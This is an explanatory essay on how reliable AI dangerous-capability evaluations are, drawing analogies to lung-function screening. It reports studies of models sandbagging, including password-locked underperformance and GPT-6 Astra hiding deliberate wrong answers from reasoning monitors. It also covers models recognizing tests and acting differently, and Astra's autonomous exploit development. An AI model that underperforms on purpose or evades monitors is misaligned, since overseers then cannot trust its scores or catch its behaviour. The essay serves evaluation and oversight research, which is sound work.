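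OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-6 Astra on several biology tests. One has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. The model scored 63 percent, well below the indicative threshold of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent, high enough to flag the model.

The 90 percent is an upper bound, because the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. The two scores are equivalent to 38 and 54 correct answers, so the model refused 16 questions. Leaving those out gives 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the threshold. That figure could still be too high if the refused questions were harder than the rest. The adjustment made less difference on OpenAI's other three tests at this level, where it added between 4 and 15 points and moved no score across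 its threshold. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra refused much more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so raw scores are becoming a worse guide to ability.

Removing refusals doesn't always help. On three new tests of more advanced biological design, OpenAI compared the ordinary model with a helpful-only version:

| Test | Ordinary model | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
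| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the other, so refusals probably did not keep these scores below the thresholds.

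Better tools can make a much larger difference. A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of common memory flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. Any cut-off between 5 and 71 percent would have cleared the model with the first set of tools and flagged it with the second. Newer models may depend less on scaffolds because developers train them to use tools, but Barnett and Thiergart call this prediction very uncertain.

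The wording of the questions also affects the result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best set of questions for each model, instead of using one fixed set, raised scores by up to 0.08. The questions that worked best for one model could leave another scoring near 0.5, so a tester who reuses last year's prompts may wrongly conclude that a new model lacks an ability.

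Repeated attempts also raise scores. If a model succeeds on a task 10 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.9^5) and a 96 percent chance in 30. Counting the best attempt is fair when an attacker could see which one had worked, as with breaking into a computer. It is misleading on a multiple-choice test, where someone guessing among four answers would be right at least once in five tries 76 percent of the time. Spirometry doesn't have this problem, because a patient can't reach a high FVC by luck.

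Testers can also fine-tune a model on a few correctly solved examples, which seems most useful when the model is underperforming on purpose. They can also read transcripts of its attempts to find out why it failed or succeeded. In transcripts from a protein-binding test it has now retired, OpenAI found that some early versions of GPT-6 Astra had picked up a clue from the name of a setting in the test software. The finished model and its helpful-only version both scored zero on that test, although the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent. If a patient's spirometry reading collapsed between visits, a technician would suspect a bad blow before a change in the lungs, and a zero from a stronger model deserves the same suspicion.

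Outside evaluators may not be able to read all of a model's reasoning. When the UK's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in as many as 80 percent of cases.

### A quality grade for evaluations

No common grade like the one for spirometry appears to exist for AI evaluations. One could borrow most of its structure:

| What the lung laboratory checks | A counterpart for a capability test |
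| --- | --- |
| The operator coached the patient hard | Testers chose prompts and tools for this particular model |
| No coughs, leaks or blockages | Few refusals, and no broken tools or grading mistakes |
| The patient blew until no more air came out | More time and more attempts no longer raise the score |
| A deep breath afterwards shows the lungs were full at the start | Brief training on correct examples doesn't raise the score |
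| The best two blows agree | Two teams using different methods get similar scores |

An evaluation that met all five conditions would get an A, and one with no valid attempts would get an F. As in spirometry, the grade would describe the quality of the test, not the model's ability. A low score would be fairly reassuring with an A but a reason to repeat the test with a D. A high score would warrant action even with a poor grade, unless the grade reflected a fault that could inflate the score, such as a leaked answer.

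OpenAI publishes some of the information needed to judge whether its tests got full effort from a model. It gives scores with and without the adjustment for refusals and says that it tried various prompts and scaffolds. Its report on GPT-6 Astra also allows a rough comparison of two teams' results. On a set of virology questions, the model scored 55.8 percent in OpenAI's test, or about 60 percent without the questions it refused. SecureBio, which also leaves out refusals, got 57.8 percent with a pre-release version. The two scores that leave out refusals are close, but both could be too low.

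### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately performs below its ability in an evaluation. It might do so because someone trained it to, or because of goals it picked up in training. An ordinary consistency check would miss sandbagging if the model performed equally poorly every time.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could catch a model underperforming on purpose. One team at AISI prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were benign but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which were which. It had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity, then another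 80 in which it could also train them.

The second team classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three benign models. It got two of five right in the second phase. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate. Accidental sandbagging might also be easier to spot, because the first team was trying hard to win.

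Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on different tasks did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. The single-example training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been.

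That last problem hardly matters for a capability screen. The developer wants to know what the model can do, and if a little training raises a benign model's score, the higher score better estimates what a determined misuser could get from it. This is especially true if the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone could then do the same training. It would make sense to train briefly and retest whenever a model scores unexpectedly low, without first trying to determine whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also recommend this kind of training for now.

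The method may restore a model locked with a password more easily than one that sandbags because of its own goals. It also requires correct examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply these for abilities that people don't have, such as finding a kind of security flaw that no human has thought of.

### GPT-6 Astra and its monitors

Developers also use *monitors*, usually other AI models, to check a model's reasoning and actions for misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model could underperform without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

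OpenAI ran the main experiment on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When GPT-6 Astra was told to underperform, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. That 16-point drop is larger than the ten-point loss that tripled the misses in the invented screen. OpenAI then had a monitor read the model's reasoning to catch the deliberately wrong answers. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of GPT-6 Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of those from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it caught none of GPT-6 Astra's deliberately wrong answers.

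The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses also did poorly, even though it had access to the model's actions. It caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice questions, whatever the instructions. On the programming tasks, it caught 2.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging when the model was told to avoid detection, and less than half when it wasn't. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging if the model tried to hide it.

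These experiments show what the model can do when instructed, not that it sandbags unprompted. When OpenAI told it to underperform and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, the monitor caught about as much as before. In a separate hacking test, however, only mentioning the monitor made the model's attacks harder to detect from its reasoning, so evasion may not require an instruction. A developer needs better evidence than a monitor's failure to detect sandbagging before relying on a low score from such a model.

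### Knowing that it is a test

A patient always knows that spirometry is a test, and the technician relies on this to get full effort. The same knowledge could be a problem in a model, because a model that sandbags only in tests can do so only if it recognizes that it is being tested.

Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which kind each was. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random evaluation transcript and one random real one, the model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. The study predates the current leading models, which may well do better.

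*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study which found that spotting a test when asked, noticing one unprompted, and acting on it are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at another. It cites another in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But Li and colleagues note that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting the mentions gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes one.

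Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment that did this with a model trained to behave differently when it recognized a test. Most outside evaluators don't have this access. One of them declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation, much as a lung laboratory does when it grades a session F.

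## Confirming a flag, and acting before it is confirmed

After finding a low FVC, a doctor orders a lung-volume test and can usually wait for the result before changing anything else. A developer that waited would keep training and testing a model that might be dangerous. When early tests flagged one of its models in August 2026, OpenAI tightened security at once and spent the next few weeks finding out whether the flag was right.

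### How OpenAI confirmed the flag on Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either.

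OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. It began moving work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, added protection for the model's weights, and monitored Astra whenever it acted as an agent, even in training. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not settle the question, because the model might have learned about those older flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory could not explain all of Astra's advantage. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during this test and used them in its attacks.

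These benchmarks test only part of a browser, without all the defenses of the complete product, so OpenAI's experts also tried Astra on real software. They gave it a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it for safety without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had produced a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found their copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's defenses. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the released version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through the defenses of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

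Without the experts' check on the browser, OpenAI might have counted a success against a weakened target as proof that Astra could defeat the real one.

On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with training to refuse harmful requests, filters against misuse, and monitors that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authorization. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

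OpenAI therefore took precautions 25 days before the flag was confirmed. The expert-led attacks took only 53 hours of running time, so most of that period presumably went into preparing tests and building safeguards. OpenAI doesn't date each test, but the screening and confirmatory tiers overlapped, since experts had already contributed to the August 7 decision.

The precautions slowed work on Astra and required more computation. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused, and that monitoring a model added roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run it. The flag caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28. It had not announced a release date for Astra,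 so outsiders can't tell how much its release was delayed.

OpenAI's safeguards also affected users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate work by organizations trying to fix their own security flaws, and warned that its monitors might interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Why a working attack is better evidence than a low FVC

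A patient can have a low FVC because of small lungs, trapped air or a weak exhalation. There are fewer ways for a model to attack real software successfully without having the ability. It may have remembered the answer, faced a weakened target or received human help. OpenAI took steps to exclude each of these, so the simplest explanation for Astra's success is that it has the ability.

A low FVC multiplies the odds of restriction by only about five. If a demanding practical test caught only 30 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flagged just 0.5 percent of harmless ones, a flag would multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by 60. If 12 percent of models were dangerous, a flagged model would have an 89 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 41 percent for a flag as weak as a low FVC. The test would be a very poor way to clear models, however, because it would miss 70 percent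 of the dangerous ones.

Astra's lack of success against Irregular's fully hardened targets likewise doesn't undermine OpenAI's decision, because a failure against one target doesn't cancel a success against another. OpenAI still had to use some judgment, because its definition refers to "many" hardened systems and its experts described attacks on only a browser and an operating system.

Many AI flags, such as a high score on written questions about virology, are much weaker than this.

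### Safeguards without confirmation

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These included tighter security against theft of the model's weights and filters that blocked a narrow range of dangerous requests. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It called the protections precautionary and provisional.

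OpenAI is similarly treating Astra's biological abilities as High "precautionarily". After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, although OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be saturated. OpenAI says that laboratory trials with people might eventually change its conclusion. However, the biology flag may never get a confirmatory test like the one that followed Astra's cybersecurity flag within weeks.

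Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated AI research based on a forecast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

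Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare but makes the decision harder to check. Anyone who doubted the flag on Claude Opus 4 could in principle have run a better test on that model. Nobody can test a future model, so an outsider can check Anthropic's forecast only by examining the company's reasoning and internal data.

The three decisions also impose different burdens. Filters on a released model can obstruct legitimate users every day, while Anthropic's research threshold mainly affects what the company must report and when it needs an outside review. A developer can reasonably treat a threshold as crossed on weaker evidence if doing so triggers few requirements, but the danger is that they will stay limited even when the evidence becomes strong.

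### Treating before the diagnosis is certain

Doctors sometimes treat a patient before confirming the disease. A blood clot in the lungs can kill within hours, so a doctor who strongly suspects one may start a blood thinner while the patient waits for a scan. If the scan shows no clot, the doctor stops the drug. Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, so doctors shouldn't give them to everyone who arrives out of breath.

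Suspected restriction is usually less urgent, and the doctor loses little by waiting for a lung-volume test to confirm it. Scarring in the lungs tends to get worse over months or years, the drugs that slow it have unpleasant side effects, and the test is quick once the patient has an appointment.

A developer can compare the same costs. Taking precautions on a flag is worthwhile if:

probability that the model is dangerous × expected loss from leaving it unprotected > cost of the precautions

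Suppose, using invented figures, that confirming a flag takes a month, precautions for that month cost $50 million, and leaving a dangerous model unprotected would cause an expected loss of $500 million. The precautions are worth their cost if the model has more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If 1 percent of all models are dangerous, a model flagged by the imaginary screen used earlier has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, so the developer should wait for confirmation before taking precautions. If 12 percent are dangerous, the chance rises to 41 percent and the developer should act immediately. If the precautions would prevent only half of the loss, the chance would have to exceed 20 percent to justify them.

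A developer that acts early still needs a confirmatory test, because the precautions keep costing money. Suppose they would cost another $600 million over the following year. If the model has a 41 percent chance of being dangerous, there is a 59 percent chance that the precautions are unnecessary, so the expected waste is $354 million. A $1 million deep test is well worth its cost, as long as the developer would trust a negative result enough to lift the precautions.

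A developer that has already built its safeguards may see little reason to check whether they are necessary. Confirming the need would change nothing, while disproving it would require someone to take responsibility for removing them. Meanwhile, biologists with legitimate questions keep getting refusals. Similarly, some smokers use inhalers despite normal spirometry and no evidence that the drugs help them. A provisional safeguard should therefore come with a date for the confirmatory test.

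Delay can also let less careful competitors get ahead, as Anthropic argues, but a developer can take precautions without stopping all its work. OpenAI paused the work that failed its new security requirements and let other work continue. It could reverse these steps if the flag turned out to be wrong.

Safeguards take time to build, which is another reason not to wait for confirmation. In an essay from METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial points out that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts only after a trial has confirmed the danger will have no safeguard ready. The researcher therefore separates the decision to develop a safeguard from the decision to rely on it. Weak evidence can justify developing a safeguard, and using it early helps engineers reduce the number of harmless questions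 it blocks.

### No agreed test for "meaningful help"

Doctors can confirm or rule out restriction by measuring total lung capacity. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is whether a model gives "meaningful assistance" to a novice, and there is no agreed way to measure that. A developer would have to decide who counts as a novice, which task to set, what other help to allow, and how large an improvement is meaningful.

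The most direct test so far is the laboratory trial mentioned earlier. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

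The participants spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
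| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result is in the first row, where the models made no significant difference. Only the last row shows a statistically significant gain. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so the models may have made success less likely or more than twice as likely.

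The range is so wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given how few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. That trial would cost about $8 million at the same price per participant, although some costs wouldn't rise in proportion.

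*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026, not the Zhang who compared developers' policies), the trial on computer-based tasks described earlier, points the other way. Models made novices about four times as accurate, and novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so a more skillful user could gain even more.

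The trials disagree partly because they measure different things. Many participants in the laboratory needed to learn physical skills, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Some also used the models poorly, with 40 percent never uploading an image for advice. Whether the models gave "meaningful help" depends on what the term covers. They helped a great deal with planning and knowledge, but Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that they helped participants finish the laboratory work.

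A developer could choose between the definitions by asking which result would predict real harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked people what they would conclude if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold improvement, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The developer could use estimates like this to set its threshold at the amount of extra risk it won't accept. But it would then rely heavily on forecasts, and forecasters had expected 27 percent of the people with models to complete the core tasks.

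Even a good trial takes too long to guide most releases. According to METR's essay, this one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The question set LAB-Bench cost more to build, at $2.9 million, but a developer can quickly rerun it on each new model, whereas every new trial needs more people and more weeks in the laboratory.

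The essay suggests running such trials about twice a year on several models together and using the results to check the automated tests, much as Glady and colleagues checked their spirometry rule against lung volumes. The trials would show what a given benchmark score means for a person at a laboratory bench, and developers could then use that benchmark between trials. The method is suitable only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it would not work for models with published weights. Developers would also learn little about experts, because they are harder to recruit and it is harder to judge whether they have designed something new and dangerous.

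### What an outside evaluator needs to see

Developers often ask outside evaluators to confirm their conclusions but don't always give them enough access to do it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators can usually only send a model questions and read its answers, and often have days rather than weeks. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

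Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access:

1. Evaluators can query the model and see its answers, and get minimal information about it.
2. They also get some data from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and substantial information about how the company built and tested it.
3. They can examine and retrain the model itself, and get comprehensive information about it.

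The first level may be enough for a minor update, while the third is better suited to a large jump in ability or a release that depends on the evaluation. Deeper access reduces misses, for instance by letting evaluators retrain a model that may be sandbagging. More time can also reduce false alarms, since evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result or fix a broken one. The main drawbacks are that secrets could leak and that the company's staff have more work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a single employee who coordinates the review.

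METR has recently done both a small and a large review at Anthropic. In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 remotely, and used five tasks. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and included 15 interviews.

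The extra access included computing budgets, forecasts for a future model and test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimated speedup on one index of ability from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. An evaluator who saw only public models would therefore have made a less accurate estimate.

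METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so even with an unusually thorough review, METR couldn't determine with confidence whether the company had reached it. The estimate also depended on the method, falling to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers in the index.

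Access mattered more for showing how Anthropic had described its own evidence. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's public August report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

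The public can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing material. A doctor who doubts a lung-volume result can look at the measurements or send the patient to another laboratory, but repeating the work behind METR's estimate would require Anthropic's permission.

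## What a negative result permits

A model that the screen clears usually gets no further testing, so the developer has to decide how far to trust the clean result. That depends on how often the screen misses what it is meant to detect and how soon the result goes out of date.

### Four causes of a miss

The simplest cause of a false negative is a cut-off that is too high. The test measured the right ability and captured the model's best performance, but the developer treated an unsafe score as safe. These misses cluster just below the cut-off, so a developer can catch many of them by running deeper tests on models that scored there.

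In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one indicator was 1.97 against a cut-off of 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. Brinsa reports METR's view that calling the speedup "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's later estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test tasks. With that much uncertainty, 1.97 is hardly evidence that the true value is below 2.

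A test can also measure the wrong thing, as written questions do if they don't predict success in a laboratory. Such a test misses cases at any score, and only a different kind of test can catch them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which a model's refusals were a poor indicator of how dangerous its protein designs were.

Sometimes the developer has defined the danger too narrowly. Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 because it could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that AI could run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of the research. Progress might then speed up enormously without any model meeting Anthropic's definition.

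Poor effort or sandbagging gives a capable model a low score. Evaluators can detect this when better prompts, tools or a little training raise the score, or when another team gets a much better result. In 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but a gap that large was a good reason to repeat the test.

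Finally, a negative result may be correct at the time of the test but become outdated. A patient with healthy lungs can develop scarring a few years later. A released model can become more dangerous when users build better tools for it or someone trains it further. Retesting catches this if the warning signs come early enough. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers rely on a gap between the first signs of a dangerous ability and the ability itself. If the gap is short, the ability may appear between two scheduled tests, and if there is no gap, even frequent tests give no warning.

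After a miss is discovered, the developer can look for the cause by repeating the original test in the same way. A higher score means the model has changed. If the score is the same, the developer can repeat the test with better tools. A higher score then points to poor effort in the first test if those tools already existed, or to later progress in tools if they didn't. If the score still doesn't change, the likely cause is the cut-off if the score was close to it, or the test itself if the score was far below.

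### Why misses go uncounted

A man usually has a prostate biopsy only if his blood test is abnormal, so nobody learns how many men with normal blood tests have cancer. Studies that rely on patients selected this way have *verification bias*, which makes a screen look more sensitive than it is.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

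| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan flagged 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 percent. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. If cancer was as common in the rest of each group as in those biopsied, there would be about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The scan would then have caught 67 of 117, or 57 percent. The same correction raises specificity from 58 to 91 percent.

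This mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals. The main studies of spirometry and restriction largely avoid it because every patient had both tests.

AI developers could easily make a worse version of the mistake. Suppose the imaginary screen from earlier, with 86 percent sensitivity, tests 1,000 models, 120 of them dangerous. It flags 103 of the dangerous models and clears the other 17. If the developer gives the deep test only to flagged models, it confirms the 103 and finds none of the 17, so the screen appears to have caught every dangerous model.

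Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 had a related flaw. Anthropic asked whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and five employees did not at first choose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though it saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees. But because Anthropic followed up only on the less reassuring answers, the process could make the results more reassuring and was very unlikely to make them less so.

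The most reassuring answer available was "less than 50 percent", so an employee's estimate of 40 percent would have counted as evidence that the model was safe.

Researchers sometimes use a weaker test to check patients whom a screen has cleared. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lungs in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up that found no evidence of a clot. Using the better test mainly for positive results can make a screen look more accurate than it is.

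Watching a released model for signs of trouble is a similar kind of follow-up. METR thought that Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a whole area of science. The absence of reports is fairly good evidence about an ability that thousands of users would notice and talk about, but it would be much weaker evidence about help with biological weapons, which few people would seek and nobody would advertise. Evidence from public use also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

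### Auditing the models that pass

A developer can check the screen by giving the deep test to a random sample of cleared models, but considerable doubt remains even if the test finds no dangerous ones. If a share *p* of cleared models are dangerous, the chance of finding none among *n* audited models is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 30 audits that find no dangerous models, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 10 percent of cleared models are dangerous. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 such audits.

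In the example with 1,000 models, the screen cleared 747. If 10 percent of those were dangerous, the screen would have missed 75 dangerous models and caught 103, a sensitivity of only 58 percent. It actually missed 17, and an audit of 30 cleared models would have about an even chance of finding none of them. At $1 million per deep test, the audit would cost $30 million, far less than the $747 million needed to test every cleared model.

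When an audit is small, a single miss can change the estimate greatly. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity would be 100 percent if none of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, 87 percent if one did, and 77 percent if two did. They also describe a study of 435 people that reported 100 percent sensitivity for a cervical cancer test, based on the 122 who had the reference test. One miss would have cut that figure to 70 percent.

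Staff have to audit a random sample of cleared models to estimate the miss rate for all of them. If they also audit models that worry them, they may find more misses, which is useful, but they can't treat the result as the overall rate. They should keep those models separate from the random sample. Closely related models also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, because they may all be safe for the same reason.

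Random audits are of little use at the frontier, where a developer may have only a handful of new models. Even after ten clean audits, the screen's miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The developer can instead run the screen on models already known to have the dangerous ability and see whether it flags them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are now known cases for cybersecurity, so a new cybersecurity screen that cleared either would be a poor one. But with only two known cases, a screen that flagged both could still miss up to 78 percent of such models.

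Taylor and colleagues used models with known hidden abilities to test methods for detecting sandbagging, but said their ten models were too few to estimate error rates.

There is more data on ordinary abilities. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) took 14 models with known scores on four expensive benchmarks for AI agents, which include tasks such as repairing real software. From 19 cheap benchmarks, they picked the 100 or so questions that best predicted those scores. To check the method, they left out one model at a time and predicted its scores from the others. The average error was under four points, and running the selected questions cost less than 1 percent as much as running the full benchmarks.

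That accuracy would be good enough to clear a model predicted to score far below a cut-off, but not one close to it. The method also put about 15 percent of model pairs in the wrong order. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a similar idea, predicting scores on many benchmarks from scores on ten or fewer. Its selection procedure sometimes chose two versions of the same benchmark, and the second would add little to a screen meant to catch different kinds of danger.

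The expensive benchmarks in these studies were also automated, so neither study shows that cheap questions can predict what a person could do with a model in a laboratory.

### Can a clean screen be enough?

Frequent releases and the cost of expert studies are both reasons to certify a model from the screen alone, as long as dangerous models are rare and missing one would not do too much harm. Another reason is that a model may be so far below the threshold that even a badly run test would reveal whether it was dangerous.

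Anthropic used this last argument in 2024. It admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A staff member argued that although the tests had drawn out significantly less than the models could do, the models were so far below the thresholds that better technique was unlikely to get them there. Anthropic's staff also distinguished a "yellow line", the score at which they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, from a higher "red line", at which the model would definitely have it. Using the yellow line as the cut-off leaves a safety margin.

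A developer can work out whether the margin is wide enough. Suppose the cut-off is 60 points out of 100 and a model scores 30. The developer adds 5 points for chance and 10 for better prompts and tools, which brings the model to 45, still 15 points below the cut-off. A model that scored 42 would be only 3 points below it. The allowances are hard to choose. Ten points would have been far too few for GPT-4 Turbo, which gained 66 points from a better scaffold.

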